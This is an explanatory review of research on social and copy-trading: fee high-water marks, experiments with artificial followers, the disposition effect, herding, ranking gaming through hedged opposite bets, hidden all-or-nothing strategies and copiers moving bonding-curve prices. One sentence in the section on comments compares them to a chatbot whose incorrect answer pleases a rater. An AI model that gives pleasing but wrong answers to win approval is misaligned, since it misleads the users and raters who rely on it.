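A high-water mark complicates the provider's choice, because the distance to the mark affects both today's fee and later ones. In studies of wikifolio, Doering and Jonen (2018), in *Risk-shifting under convex incentives*, report that providers take more risk as they approach the mark, while Scheckenbach and colleagues report that they take less.

Both answers make sense in theory. The provider in the earlier example has a 10% fee, a mark of 1,000,000 euros and a choice between a sure 1% gain and an even bet on ±10%. If the portfolio is at its mark, the bet earns the provider 4,000 euros more on average than the sure gain, as before. If the portfolio is 5% below the mark, at 950,000, the sure gain earns no fee. A winning bet takes the portfolio to 1,045,000 and earns a fee of 4,500, so the bet is worth 2,250 on average. With one round to play, the provider therefore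 gains more from betting at the mark than below it.

Now suppose there are two rounds and no reset between them. The provider does best to bet in the second round whatever happens in the first, so the only choice left is whether to bet in the first as well. A provider who starts at the mark and loses 10% in the first round is left with 900,000. Even a win in the second round only brings the portfolio back to 990,000, so the first loss rules out a later fee. A provider who starts 5% below the mark has less to lose in this way.

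| Average gain in fees from betting now instead of taking 1% | One round left | Two rounds left |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio at its mark | 4,000 | 1,700 |
| Portfolio 5% below its mark | 2,250 | 2,090 |

The figures ignore the small effect of fees on the portfolio's value. The bet still pays in all four cases, but with two rounds left, the incentive to take it is slightly stronger below the mark than at it.

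Models with an endless future give similar results. *Hedge Fund Fee Structure and Risk Exposure* (Braun and Roche, 2017) solves the problem for a hedge fund manager who never retires, is indifferent to risk and earns both a management fee and a performance fee. This manager puts a larger share of the fund into stocks the further the fund is from its mark, and the share rises faster as the distance grows. Real hedge funds seem to behave somewhat like this. *The Downside of High Water Marks* (Ray, 2015) found that funds that fall below their marks later have more volatile returns and lower expected returns for the risk they take.

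Both wikifolio studies use data from the same platform, so platform differences can't explain the disagreement. In the earlier study, as Scheckenbach describes it, Doering and Jonen related monthly changes in risk to the previous month's distance from the mark. Providers close to their marks held less cash and diversified less, especially in the last quarter of the year.

Scheckenbach and colleagues studied 15,636 portfolios run by 7,091 providers from April 2012 to April 2016. They measured each portfolio's weekly risk by the standard deviation of its daily returns, and its closeness to its mark by its value on the previous Friday as a share of that mark. A rise from 90% to 100% of the mark was associated with a fall in this standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.16 percentage points, depending on the controls, or roughly a tenth of the 1.16% average. They found the same pattern in week-to-week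 changes in risk.

The difference between weekly and monthly data doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because Scheckenbach reports similar results from monthly data. The researchers offer another way to reconcile the studies. When they included closeness on each of the last two Fridays together, closeness on the more recent Friday was associated with lower risk (a coefficient of −0.0296) and closeness on the earlier Friday with higher risk (+0.0186). They consider the result for the earlier Friday consistent with Doering and Jonen.

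I don't think that works, though.

If two portfolios are equally close to their marks now, the one that was closer a week earlier has just lost money. By these coefficients, a portfolio that has dropped from 100% to 90% of its mark has a standard deviation 0.19 points higher than one that was at 90% on both Fridays. That is an effect of recent losses, whereas Doering and Jonen describe providers who take more risk because a fee is within reach.

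The link with recent losses also raises a problem for the main result. Share prices tend to swing more after they fall, so when the market drops, portfolios move away from their marks and become more volatile even if their owners do nothing. Scheckenbach and colleagues controlled for the portfolio's risk in the previous week and, in the fullest version, for the year and month, but not for market volatility in a given week. Some of the extra risk far from the mark may therefore come from the market. Cash and diversification more directly reflect the provider's own decisions, which favours Doering and Jonen's evidence.

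The time of year could explain part of the disagreement. Because wikifolio resets every mark at the end of December, a loss late in the year barely reduces the next year's fees. The provider is then almost in the position of having one round left, when betting at the mark is most attractive. Earlier in the year, a loss can block fees for months. Both theories would fit a pattern of more risk near the mark in the last quarter and less in the other three, and Doering and Jonen found their effect mainly in the last quarter. Similarly, *Delegated Portfolio Management and Risk Taking of Hedge Funds* reports that hedge funds take more risk around October, shortly before they determine their annual fees.

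The type of portfolio may also matter. About 22% of the weekly observations came from portfolios that could hold leveraged products. In the full data, these portfolios became less risky near the mark, but by less than the others did. In a smaller sample from November 2015 to April 2016, they became riskier near it, while the others still became less risky. A study with many leveraged portfolios could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one with few.

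A better test would hold each asset's volatility fixed and measure only the changes in risk that come from the provider's trades. It would also separate the last quarter from the rest of the year.

Fees may not explain either pattern. Only 27% of the weekly observations in Scheckenbach came from portfolios that were open to followers' money, and the rest couldn't earn a fee. Opening a portfolio to investors made no consistent difference to how much the mark mattered, though it should have mattered much more if fees drove the behaviour. Some providers may have been building a record in the hope of later fees, but many seem to have managed risk in much the same way whether or not they could earn them.

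## How traders respond to gaining and losing followers

An audience might affect even traders who earn nothing from it, and there are good reasons to expect opposite effects.

Gaining followers might make traders bolder, because new followers are exciting and can easily be taken as proof of skill. Overconfident traders tend to trade more often and act on weaker opportunities. But an audience might also make traders careful, because losing money in public is more embarrassing than losing it in private. A trader who fears that embarrassment could wait for safer trades and borrow less.

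The effect of losing followers is just as hard to predict. If having followers inflates a trader's confidence, losing them should reduce it. But a trader who minds losing followers might take more risk to win them back.

It is hard to tell from ordinary trading records whether gaining or losing followers changes how much risk traders take. A lucky month brings in followers, but it also leaves the trader richer and more confident, and either could lead to bigger bets. A clean test needs followers to be assigned at random.

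### An experiment with artificial followers

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Audience Size as a Reference Point*, report a test of this kind. The company behind a large cryptocurrency platform ran it in the summer of 2023 and gave the researchers the data. Traders link their exchange accounts to the platform, so everyone can see their real positions and profits. Followers receive an alert when a trader acts, but their accounts don't copy the action automatically. Traders earn nothing for having followers, so fees can't explain any change in their behaviour.

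The company randomly picked 12,000 active traders, meaning people who had opened or closed at least one position in the four weeks from 8 July. The median trader had nine followers. Over the next four weeks, artificial accounts followed about three quarters of them. Of these, traders who started with nine followers or fewer gained one a week, and those with more gained nine a week. The company added no followers to the other traders' counts.

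| First four weeks | No followers added | Followers added |
|---|---|---|
| Average leverage | 3.73 | 4.30 |
| Positions opened | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| Share of positions that made money | 47.7% | 45.9% |
| Average return | 15.3% | −0.8% |

Leverage here is the value of a trader's positions divided by the trader's own money. At a leverage of 3.73, a trader loses about 37% of that money when the price falls 10%, and at 4.30 the loss is 43%. So the traders who gained followers made more bets and borrowed more to make them, as you'd expect if an audience makes people bolder.

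The additional bets seem to have been poor. If every trader were average, those without new followers would have had about 14 winning positions and 15.5 losing ones, while those with new followers would have had 15.5 winners and 18.5 losers. By this rough count, only about a third of the extra positions made money. Higher leverage alone should have magnified the average gain, at least among traders whose losses didn't wipe them out, so worse choices probably explain much of the fall in returns.

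Traders with larger audiences were more cautious to begin with, with an average leverage of 3.24 compared with 4.31 for those with nine followers or fewer. They also raised their leverage more in response to new followers, by 0.64 compared with 0.47. But they were gaining nine followers a week and the others only one, so we can't tell from this comparison which group is more sensitive to an audience.

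### How much worse did they do?

A fall of 16 percentage points in four weeks is very large for such a small cause, and there is reason to doubt the exact figure. Across all 12,000 traders, the median return in those weeks was about −43%, while the best was above 3,300%, so a few huge gains heavily affect any average.

When Xu and colleagues dropped inactive traders and anyone who had gained or lost more than 90%, the effect halved to about 8 points. This smaller figure depends less on a few accounts, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. If new followers led some traders to lose nearly everything, dropping those traders leaves out the worst of the damage.

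The evidence on behaviour is much firmer than the evidence on returns. The effect on leverage is about 13 times its standard error and the effect on the number of positions about 15 times, compared with five times for returns. A separate experiment during a falling market gave similar results, so they are unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of month.

Higher leverage should also spread returns out more, but the evidence that it did is weak. Based on the published standard errors, returns had a standard deviation of roughly 160 percentage points among traders who gained followers and 150 among those who didn't. With returns this extreme, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

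It is unclear whether experience protects traders from the effect of new followers. Xu and colleagues found no significant effect on performance among the tenth of traders who had been on the platform longest. But a tenth of the sample gives a standard error about three times as large, or around 10 points if these traders' returns are as spread out as everyone else's, so even a fall of 16 points wouldn't have been statistically significant.

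### Taking the followers away

In the second four weeks, the company divided the traders who had gained followers into three groups. One group kept gaining followers at the same rate, another lost them at that rate, and the third received no further intervention.

Traders who lost followers took more risk. Compared with the group left alone, they raised their leverage by a further 0.34, opened two more positions and earned 12 points less. Liangfei Qiu, one of the researchers, had expected removing followers to reverse the original effect, according to ExpertFile's *Chasing followers makes crypto traders perform worse on social investment sites* (2025).

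Xu and colleagues conclude that the harm from gaining followers persists even after the followers leave. But their main comparison omits the traders whose follower counts the company never changed, who matter for this claim. The first row of the table gives those traders' approximate second-phase results, calculated from the averages for all 12,000 traders.

| Second four weeks | Average leverage | Positions opened | Average return |
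|---|---|---|---|
| Never given followers | about 3.66 | about 29.8 | about 37% |
| Gained followers, then left alone | 3.62 | 28.9 | 34% |
| Gained followers, then gained more | 3.76 | 30.1 | 27% |
| Gained followers, then lost them | 3.95 | 31.0 | 22% |

Traders who had gained followers and kept them were using about as much leverage as traders who had never gained any. Their boldness seems to have worn off once they stopped gaining followers. Even those who continued to gain followers were only slightly bolder than those who had never gained any, perhaps because one more follower means less to someone who already has several new ones. On this reading, gaining or losing followers temporarily increases risk taking, but having a larger audience has no lasting effect.

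Some of that fading could be an artifact, because Xu and colleagues recorded a zero for anyone who didn't trade during a phase. If the first phase led more of the traders with new followers to quit, their zeros would lower the group's later averages and hide any boldness among those who remained. The comparison between the three groups that had gained followers doesn't have this problem, because all three received the same treatment in the first phase.

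Losing followers had a worse effect on leverage than gaining more did, by 0.19, more than three times the standard error. There was no clear difference in returns. Once Xu and colleagues dropped extreme and inactive accounts, both groups earned about 3.2 points less than the group left alone.

### Reference points and overconfidence

Xu and colleagues use prospect theory, an account of risky choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, to explain why losing followers makes traders take more risk. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as the price they paid for a share, and losses hurt more than equal gains please. People also tend to avoid risk when they are above the reference point and take risks when they are below it. A trader who is used to having 50 followers may experience a drop to 41 as a loss and take bigger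 risks to get back to 50.

If traders think this way, falling from 100 followers to 99 should bother them more than falling from 99 to 98, since people pay special attention to round numbers. Xu and colleagues found something similar. When the company's removals left a trader's follower count with one fewer digit, the trader's leverage was a further 0.77 higher that week, and returns were a further 4.6 points lower.

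The test is weaker than it looks because it adjusts for the week but not for how many followers the trader started with. Most of the lost digits probably came from traders with small audiences dropping from ten followers to nine, because the others had gained 36 followers before the removals began. Traders with small audiences used more leverage even in the groups left alone during the second phase, where the gap was 0.57, so much of the extra leverage may have nothing to do with losing a digit. Comparing each trader before and after the drop would be a better test.

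A simpler explanation is that any change in the follower count reminds traders that people are watching, which leads them to trade. The platform notifies traders when someone new follows them, and every trader the researchers interviewed knew that followers received alerts about their trades. Such reminders would explain the bursts of activity after both gains and losses. They would less easily explain why losing followers raised leverage more than gaining them did, so the reference-point explanation still has some support.

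For the effect of gaining followers, Xu and colleagues favour overconfidence. Their main evidence is that traders who had made money the week before reacted more strongly. Compared with traders who had neither made money nor gained followers, average leverage was higher by

- 0.30 for those who had only made money
- 0.35 for those who had only gained followers
- 0.97 for those who had done both.

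The combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate ones, which we would expect if winners take their new followers as recognition of their skill. But nobody measured the traders' confidence, and winners might also have been paying more attention to the platform and so have been more likely to notice the new followers. From the second week on, the added followers could themselves have affected who made money, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

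In a small laboratory experiment, Breitmayer, Mensmann and Pelster (2018, *Social recognition and investor overconfidence*) had 66 students in Lüneburg invest fictional money in real but disguised stocks over five rounds. After the third round, the experimenters falsely told one group of students that between one and three observers at another university had entrusted them with money. By the next round, these students' confidence in making profitable choices had risen more than that of students who were told nothing.

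An observer's decision to follow a student is weak evidence about which stock will go up, so it gave the students no good reason to feel more confident. This makes overconfidence a more plausible explanation of what happened on the cryptocurrency platform. The study doesn't show that confidence affected risk taking, though, because it measured only how confident the students felt.

### When the followers are real

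Artificial followers are useful for identifying causes, but they don't invest money in copying a trader. Breitmayer and colleagues also studied a platform where followers did, using data from 2012 to 2015. They paired each of 19,777 investors who had gained a first copier with an investor nobody had copied, matching them on past trading, returns and use of leverage. In the month after gaining their first copier, investors made about 29 more trades than their counterparts. The increase was similar for men and women, and slightly smaller, at 25 trades, for investors aged 34 or younger.

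Like Xu and colleagues, they found that people traded especially heavily when good returns coincided with new followers. Pelster (2019), in *Attracting attention from peers*, similarly reports that traders who draw attention on a social trading platform trade more and are more willing to take risks, and suggests excitement as the reason. Excitement and overconfidence would look much the same in a trading record, and a trader could easily feel both.

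The matching can't rule out every other explanation. An investor who becomes enthusiastic about trading may post more and attract a first copier in the same month, and would trade more even if the copier had no effect. Investors on this platform also earned money when others copied them, so they may have made some of the extra trades to attract more copiers.

The two sets of results conflict on how traders respond to losing followers. Investors in Breitmayer's data traded less after their number of copiers fell, whereas the cryptocurrency traders traded more. The cryptocurrency experiment is better evidence of cause and effect because the company removed its artificial followers regardless of what the trader had done. Copiers usually leave for a reason, such as poor results or a trader's waning interest, and either could reduce trading on its own. Breitmayer and colleagues controlled for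 past returns and activity, but waning interest is hard to control for.

The conflict may still be real. A trader who loses one anonymous follower can hope to replace them by next week. A trader whose paying copiers withdraw their money after a bad month loses income as well as status, and might reasonably conclude that the strategy wasn't working.

Xu and colleagues didn't test how payment and audience size interact. The traders they studied had also chosen to publish their trades, so they may care about followers more than most people do. Cryptocurrency markets never close and allow heavy borrowing, so a sudden burst of confidence can do a lot of damage there. It might have little effect on investors who buy index funds once a month.

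### Holding on to losing trades

Fear of losing face doesn't have to produce caution. It can also make a trader refuse to admit a mistake. Investors commonly sell their winning positions too early and keep their losing ones too long, a habit known as the disposition effect. A standard measure of it is

(gains taken ÷ all gains) − (losses taken ÷ all losses)

where "all gains" counts the winning positions a trader has closed as well as those still open, and likewise for losses. Someone with ten winning and ten losing positions who closes six of the winners and two of the losers scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A trader with no such habit scores zero.

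The habit can make a portfolio riskier while making its record look better. A trader who refuses to close a position that is down 10% will often see it recover, and can then count it as a win. But sometimes the position keeps falling until the loss is very large, especially if the trade used borrowed money. *Social media interactions and biases in investment decisions* (Pelster and Romero Gonzalez, 2016) reports this pattern among traders on eToro in 2012. About 85% of them made money on more than half of their trades, but for about 90%, the average loss was bigger than the average gain.

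Being watched could make traders more or less likely to hold on to losing trades. Closing a losing trade confirms the failure, so a proud trader may keep it open and hope it recovers. But if the audience can already see the open loss, the trader may prefer to close it.

Several studies find that attention strengthens the disposition effect, the tendency to close winning positions sooner than losing ones. In *Peer attention and the disposition effect*, Liêu used records of 145,792 users of a social trading platform from 2012 to 2015. Their average disposition effect score was 0.36. It rose after a trader received a first like or comment, which brought no money, and rose further as more people paid attention. Traders both closed winners faster and held losers longer. The increase lasted for about three months and then took almost nine more to disappear, far longer than the boldness in the cryptocurrency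 experiment seems to have lasted.

According to Liêu's summary of earlier work, Heimer (2016) found that the disposition effect was about twice as strong once investors began trading in public view, and Pelster and Hofmann (2018) found that it increased further when people became signal providers. Pelster and Hofmann attribute this to providers' fear for their reputation and sense of responsibility for their followers. Holding on to losing positions would be an odd result of responsibility, since followers share in the losses.

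In *Effects of Transparency* (2016), Glaser and Risius studied 178 traders on ZuluTrade. They report in LSE Business Review's *The side effect of scrutinising traders in social trading platforms* (2017) that a larger share of the trades a trader closed made money on the day after followers put in more capital. The share was lower on days when the trader closed positions that had been open for a long time. Glaser and Risius infer that traders take quick profits to please new followers and let losses build up.

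That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. New money tends to arrive during a good run, and if the run lasts another day, it would also raise the share of winning trades. A similar doubt applies to Pelster and Romero Gonzalez's finding that when a trade had many followers, traders on eToro were more likely to add to it and less likely to close it, especially if it was losing money. A trade that stays open longer has more time to collect followers, so holding on may have attracted them.

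Other studies find that an audience weakens the disposition effect. In *Does a scopic regime erode the disposition effect?*, Gemayel and Preda (2018) compared a social trading platform with a traditional currency broker and found a smaller effect among the social platform's signal providers. A scopic regime is their term for a place where everyone can constantly watch everyone else. However, Liêu points out that the two businesses differed in more than visibility and may have attracted different kinds of trader.

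Lukas, Eshraghi and Danbolt, in *Transparency and Investment Decisions*, avoided that problem by following a single platform as it made portfolios public in stages. The disposition effect fell by about 35% once others could see people's trades and holdings. But traders there could choose when to publish, according to Liêu, so some may have tidied up their portfolios first.

Traders who earn fees have a practical reason to manage their image, and Gemayel and Preda suggest that differences in pay explain the conflicting results. But the studies of unpaid traders also disagree. *Could social interaction reduce the disposition effect?* (Jin, Li and Zhu, 2021) examined 4,732 traders on Xueqiu, a Chinese platform where traders earn nothing for attracting followers. Those with more followers had a smaller disposition effect, the reverse of what Liêu found with unpaid likes and comments. At least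 half the traders had no followers at the end of the period, so this result rests on a minority.

What the audience can see may matter more than whether it pays the trader. If a trader's page draws attention to current holdings, an open loss is embarrassing, and the trader can remove it from view by selling. If the page draws attention to the share of closed trades that made money, selling at a loss lowers that share, while waiting does no harm that anyone will notice. This explanation would fit the platform that Lukas and colleagues studied, where the change was that holdings became visible. It fits Liêu's results less well, because users of the platform in that study could also see one another's portfolios.

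None of these studies assigned an audience at random, and nobody seems to have measured the disposition effect in an experiment like the cryptocurrency one. In that experiment, traders who gained followers closed a smaller share of their positions at a profit, which is hard to reconcile with a rush to take quick gains. They may have been too busy opening new positions to worry about how the old ones looked.

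### Doing what the other leaders do

Signal providers can also protect their reputations by making the same trades as everyone else. They can blame the market for a loss that every other leading trader shares, but losing money on an unusual bet makes them look foolish. Gemayel and Preda (2018), in *Does a scopic regime produce conformism?*, investigated whether providers who compete for copiers under constant observation imitate one another. According to Liêu, they found excessive herding. Herding can have causes other than reputation, since traders who read the same news may reach the same conclusion independently, and watching a rival's trades is an easy way to get ideas.

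Conformity can raise followers' risk even when it leaves a provider's own risk unchanged or makes the provider's position in the ranking safer. Suppose a follower divides $1,000 equally among five providers, each with monthly returns that have a standard deviation of 10%. If the five trade independently, the follower's combined return has a standard deviation of about 4.5%. If they imitate one another enough for each pair's returns to have a correlation of 0.5, it rises to about 7.7%. If all five make identical trades, it's 10%, the same as if the follower had copied only one of them.

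## Acting for show, gaming rankings and hiding losses

A signal provider may be able to attract more followers without trading better or more boldly, by posting cheerful comments, using a trick that lifts a portfolio up the ranking, or choosing a strategy whose losses come late. People sometimes call this behaviour performative, a word with two meanings. One is display, which is behaviour chosen for how it looks to an audience rather than for what it achieves. The other is self-fulfilling success, where the audience's reaction helps to produce the result that the audience then admires. For example, if copiers' orders push up the price of whatever a trader has just bought, the trader may make a real profit that isn't evidence of good judgement.

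### Comments that attract money

*Do Individual Investors Trade on Investment-related Internet Postings?* (Ammann and Schaub, 2020) studies a European platform where traders can post comments next to their portfolios. The data cover 2,161 portfolios, about 29,000 comments and 234 million euros of followers' transactions from January 2013 to December 2014.

On the day after a comment, followers' net investment in a portfolio was 6% above its daily average. New investments rose by 11.6%, but withdrawals also rose, by 4.1%. The average portfolio took in a net 106 euros a day, so the increase was only about 6 euros, although the effect lasted for around three weeks. Comments with more positive words attracted more money.

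Neither the comments nor their tone predicted a portfolio's later returns. The trades followers made after reading comments did about as well as their other trades, and both tended to lag behind standard benchmarks.

Traders post more after good results, which attract followers anyway, so Ammann and Schaub controlled for past returns and compared each portfolio with itself over time. The link between posting and gaining followers remained, even in further tests that dropped comments coinciding with news about a holding or a change in the portfolio. They also ran an experiment in which people chose between two portfolios from the platform, one randomly assigned a positive comment and the other a negative one. People were more likely to choose the portfolio with the positive comment, and the effect was stronger among those who knew less about finance. On the platform itself, only small investors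 responded to comments.

We can't tell from the study why traders write comments. Positive words were three times as common as negative ones. Traders used more positive words after good returns but didn't use more negative words after bad returns. That looks like showing off, but a trader who was just proud of a good month would write the same way.

The same doubt applies to traders who credit themselves for their success. Czaja and Röder (2020), in *Self-attribution bias and overconfidence among nonprofessional traders*, analysed more than 44,000 comments on a large social trading platform. They found that self-crediting traders later underperformed but attracted more money. LeCompte, in *Social Trading Leader Overconfidence and Influence*, gives figures from a 2018 version of the study, which covered 3,519 portfolios. Self-crediting traders lost 1.14% over the next 360 days, while the others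 gained 0.7%. Yet the money invested in the self-crediting traders' portfolios grew by 23% more over the next 90 days.

Czaja and Röder measured self-credit by comparing how often traders wrote in the first person and in the third. This is a crude measure, since people also write "I" when they admit a mistake. Czaja and Röder interpret the results as a sign of overconfidence. If they are right, many of these traders believed what they wrote and weren't putting on a show. Followers lose out either way, because a comment can attract money without being right, much as a chatbot's incorrect answer can please a rater.

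Comments don't seem to raise measured risk. Posting one doesn't change the portfolio. According to LeCompte, the self-crediting traders traded more and diversified less, but their later returns were no more volatile. Comments do change how much of the followers' money is exposed to the trader's decisions.

### Whatever the list puts first

Rankings attract far more money than comments do. *Stranger Danger?* (Kawai, Soska and colleagues, 2024) uses data from two cryptocurrency platforms, TraderWagon and Bybit, collected between October 2022 and August 2023. Anyone could become a leader on either platform, and leaders with copiers managed an average of about $10,000 of other people's money.

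TraderWagon's default list ranked portfolios by percentage return over the past 30 days, while Bybit's ranked them by their copiers' total profit over the past seven days. On both platforms, popularity followed the default ranking. On TraderWagon, the correlation between a portfolio's place in a ranking and its popularity was 0.53 for 30-day return and 0.20 for lifetime profit. On Bybit, it was 0.25 for 30-day return and 0.65 for copiers' total profit. If copiers had cared about 30-day return for its own sake, its correlation with popularity should have been high on both platforms.

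Bybit's 0.65 is less impressive than it looks, though, because rank and popularity raise each other. A portfolio with more copiers will usually have a larger total profit when it does well, and Kawai and colleagues themselves found that the number of copiers mainly determined a portfolio's place on that list.

The TraderWagon evidence is better. Each portfolio there could accept a limited number of copiers, usually at least 200. Before March 2023, a place on the first page was associated with a share of filled slots that was 22 percentage points higher for a typical portfolio and 77 points higher for the most popular ones. Without a first-page place, an extra 100 percentage points of return added about 3 points to that share. On a portfolio with 200 slots, 22 points is 44 copiers, who would typically bring between $1,000 and $2,000 each.

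In March 2023, TraderWagon changed its landing page, which had shown up to 18 portfolios ranked by 30-day return. The new page showed between four and eight, chosen by several measures, and the full list moved to a separate page. The first-page advantage fell from 22 points to 13 for a typical portfolio and from 77 to 62 for the most popular. Kawai and colleagues conclude that the new design weakened the ranking's influence.

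That may be true, but the new list also ranked portfolios by seven-day return, while the analysis still treated the top 20 by 30-day return as the first page. Only 44% of the portfolios in one top 20 were also in the other. Many of the portfolios that the analysis counted as first-page were therefore no longer on the first page, which would shrink the measured advantage even if copiers behaved as before. The simple correlation between 30-day rank and popularity rose slightly, to 0.57. No comparison group of users kept the old design, so other changes in the market could also have affected the result.

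### How to reach the top without skill

TraderWagon, like wikifolio, let a leader run several portfolios at once (up to six) and close the ones that failed. Kawai and colleagues point out that a leader could therefore bet in both directions and keep the winning portfolio.

Suppose a leader puts $100 into each of two portfolios, both with ten times leverage. One bets that bitcoin will rise and the other that it will fall. If bitcoin rises by 5%, the first portfolio is worth $150 and the second $50. The leader has made nothing overall, but the first portfolio shows a return of 50%. The leader then closes the second portfolio, and the first moves up the ranking.

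Forty-four copiers now join with $1,000 each. The leader keeps the popular portfolio betting on a rise and opens an equal and opposite bet elsewhere. If bitcoin rises by another 5%, the copiers make $22,000 and the leader collects a 10% commission of $2,200. If it falls by 5%, the copiers lose $22,000 and the leader earns no commission. The leader risks almost nothing, because the leader's own two bets cancel out either way. If a rise and a fall are equally likely, the leader earns an average of $1,100 a round before trading costs.

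Requiring leaders to invest their own money wouldn't prevent this, because their stake is hedged. Ranking by percentage return also makes it cheap to enter, since turning $1 into $2 is a 100% return, which would probably be enough to reach the first page of the rankings.

On Bybit, a leader would need more money, since the list counts profit in dollars. But leaders there could copy their own portfolios to inflate the copiers' total profit. From April 2023, they could also publish several portfolios through separate accounts, and copiers had no easy way to see that one person owned them all. Bybit forbids using multiple portfolios for hedging, but it isn't clear how well it enforces the rule.

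Nobody has shown how many leaders do any of this. Kawai and colleagues present the record of one TraderWagon leader who opened dozens of portfolios. The fourth reached the front page in February 2023, and most of the later ones closed at a loss within days. This leader evidently discarded failures quickly, but the record doesn't show opposite bets. Half of all TraderWagon portfolios lasted less than three days, but that could also be because honest beginners gave up.

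The motive is easier to document. Leaders with a portfolio on the first page earned between half and three quarters of their total profit from copiers' commissions. The share was highest when the leader's own profit was tiny.

Copiers who trusted Bybit's ratings often joined too late. The platform promotes successful leaders to a Gold level, where they can have 2,000 copiers instead of 100. Copiers of a typical Gold portfolio were in profit for about a week after the promotion, and then their results turned negative. In the worst quarter of cases, copiers together lost more than $15,000 within ten days. This can happen without any cheating, because Bybit promotes leaders after a good run and some of them will have been lucky.

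A leader who places opposite bets in separate portfolios takes little total risk, even though each portfolio is very risky on its own. The published record of the surviving portfolio leaves out the failures, and people who copy that portfolio carry the risk that the leader has hedged away.

### Losses that haven't happened yet

A leader doesn't need several portfolios to hide risk. The earlier strategy of steady gains and a rare total loss does it with one. Take a bet of this kind that gains 1% with probability 1/1.01, or about 99%, and otherwise loses everything. Its expected gain is zero, because

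(1/1.01) × 1.01 = 1

so each dollar is worth a dollar on average after the bet. Now suppose a trader makes this bet every month for five years, always with the whole portfolio. The chance of winning all 60 times is

(1/1.01)^60 ≈ 0.55

About 55% of such traders will therefore have five years of unbroken gains and a total return of 82%. A risk score based on past volatility would rate them among the safest.

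Such bets are easy to find on Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy contracts that pay $1 if some event happens. A contract that costs 99 cents is almost exactly this bet, provided the price matches the true odds. In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2027) examined a week of purchases in October 2026 by 971 accounts they had picked as promising traders to copy. About 11% of the purchases were at 90 cents or more. Buying near-certainties doesn't make someone a fraud, and some of these buyers may have known more than the market did. But a series of small wins would look the same whether or not they did.

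Even five perfect years are weak evidence that a trader is skilled. Suppose one trader in ten can earn a safe 1% a month and the other nine make the all-or-nothing bet. A follower who picks a trader at random has a 10% chance of finding a skilled one. Picking from those with a perfect five-year record raises that chance to only about 17%.

Fee contracts have the same problem. Foster and Young (2010) prove in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* that no payment scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones from their past returns alone. In the example, the mimic and the skilled trader have identical records until the loss comes, so a contract based only on returns must pay them the same.

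Delaying the payment reduces the mimic's expected income by only about a quarter. If followers put $1 million into the bet and pay 20% of each month's gain, the mimic can expect to collect about $112,000 over five years. Because the bet is fair, the followers' expected loss is the same amount. If the platform instead holds all the fees until the end of the fifth year, and returns them to followers if the portfolio collapses, the mimic's expected income is still about $84,000, because more than half of mimics get through the five years without a collapse.

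Foster and Young find that unskilled managers can still earn substantial fees even when contracts postpone payment, claw back bonuses or penalize poor results. Requiring managers to invest their own savings isn't a reliable remedy either, because a fair bet loses nothing on average and so would deter only unskilled managers who dislike risk.

According to Foster and Young, being able to see the manager's positions and strategy could help. A follower who sees a portfolio full of 99-cent contracts can at least ask what happens if one fails. Many copy-trading platforms already publish their traders' positions, so copiers are better placed than the clients of a secretive fund, though they still have to look beyond the ranking and understand the positions.

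### Does a trader's conduct give a warning?

Most of the blow-ups that Peng found on Hyperliquid came without any gradual change in behaviour. The exchange lets anyone look up an account's recent orders and trades, so Peng could test in detail whether traders' behaviour gets worse before they lose money.

Peng compared each trader with their own earlier behaviour. The warning signs were a jump in leverage well beyond the trader's usual range, high leverage combined with adding to a losing position, and a sharp drop in the use of stop orders, which automatically close a trade at a set loss. Peng checked whether any of these signs appeared before the account fell 10% from its peak.

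Of the 2,477 accounts in this part of the study, 762 showed both a warning sign and a measurable fall. The median sign came eight days after the fall had begun. The sign came first in only 216 accounts, by a median of 13 days, and in all but one of these it was rising leverage. People were more often reacting to losses than showing signs before them, which fits the evidence that traders who are behind take more risk.

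Peng also built a more complex detector and fixed its settings before testing it on accounts that weren't used to develop it. The table compares it with three simpler rules.

| Warning rule | Blow-ups caught early (of 990) | False alarms (of 404 stable accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Peng's detector | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Unusually high leverage | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Rising leverage while adding to losing positions | 15.3% | 17.1% |
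| Accelerating losses | 22.7% | 22.5% |

A useful rule would flag accounts about to blow up (first column) much more often than stable ones (second column). Peng's detector flagged stable accounts about twice as often as those about to blow up. The leverage rule did slightly better than chance but still missed nine blow-ups in ten.

An earlier, smaller version of the study had found a usable detector, but the result was false because some of the apparent blow-ups were traders withdrawing their money. In the full data, 65% of the large falls in account value were withdrawals rather than trading losses, so Peng counted a fall as a blow-up only if losses accounted for at least half of it.

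Peng had to estimate the accounts' leverage from the flow of orders, and so may have missed some gradual build-up of risk. The data also come from only one exchange.

More importantly, the warning signs are all changes in behaviour, so they can't catch someone who makes the all-or-nothing bet every month. Peng's result therefore doesn't contradict Foster and Young. Looking for changes in behaviour seems to be a poor way to catch hidden risk. Checking a steady trader's holdings might still work, but Peng didn't test that.

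Peng recommends watching the account's value and stopping when it falls too far. This would limit losses that build up over days, but it wouldn't help a copier whose leader loses everything in one trade, because the money would be gone before the stop took effect.

### When copiers move the price

Traders make their records misleading when they act for show or hide losses. Success can also improve the record itself by attracting copiers, who trade right after the leader and in the same direction, which can move prices in the leader's favor.

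The clearest case is a market where a formula sets the price. New meme coins (cryptocurrencies that trade on jokes and fashion) often start out with such a formula, which traders call a bonding curve. Each purchase raises the price and each sale lowers it. On a simple curve, the first coin might cost $1.00 and each further coin a cent more. A leader buys ten coins for $10.45. Ten copiers then buy ten coins each, which pushes the price above $2. They pay $159.50 in total, or about $1.60 per coin, compared with the leader's $1.05.

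The leader now sells the ten coins back for $20.45, a gain of 96%. The copiers then sell for $149.50, so they have lost $10 and the leader has made $10. The leader didn't need to know anything about the coin. A 96% gain would also look very good in a ranking by percentage return, so it could attract more copiers, whose purchases would make the next gain larger.

*Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) proves that on such a curve, a copier who buys immediately after the leader always earns less than the leader, a difference it calls the imitation penalty. In its data, the traders worth copying made money on average, and their copiers consistently earned less than they did.

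Most markets don't set prices by formula. On Polymarket, people post offers to sell at different prices, and a buyer takes the cheapest first. If the leader takes all the contracts on offer at 40 cents, a copier who buys next may have to pay 41. But sellers can post new offers at 40 cents before the copier arrives, so the copier won't necessarily pay more.

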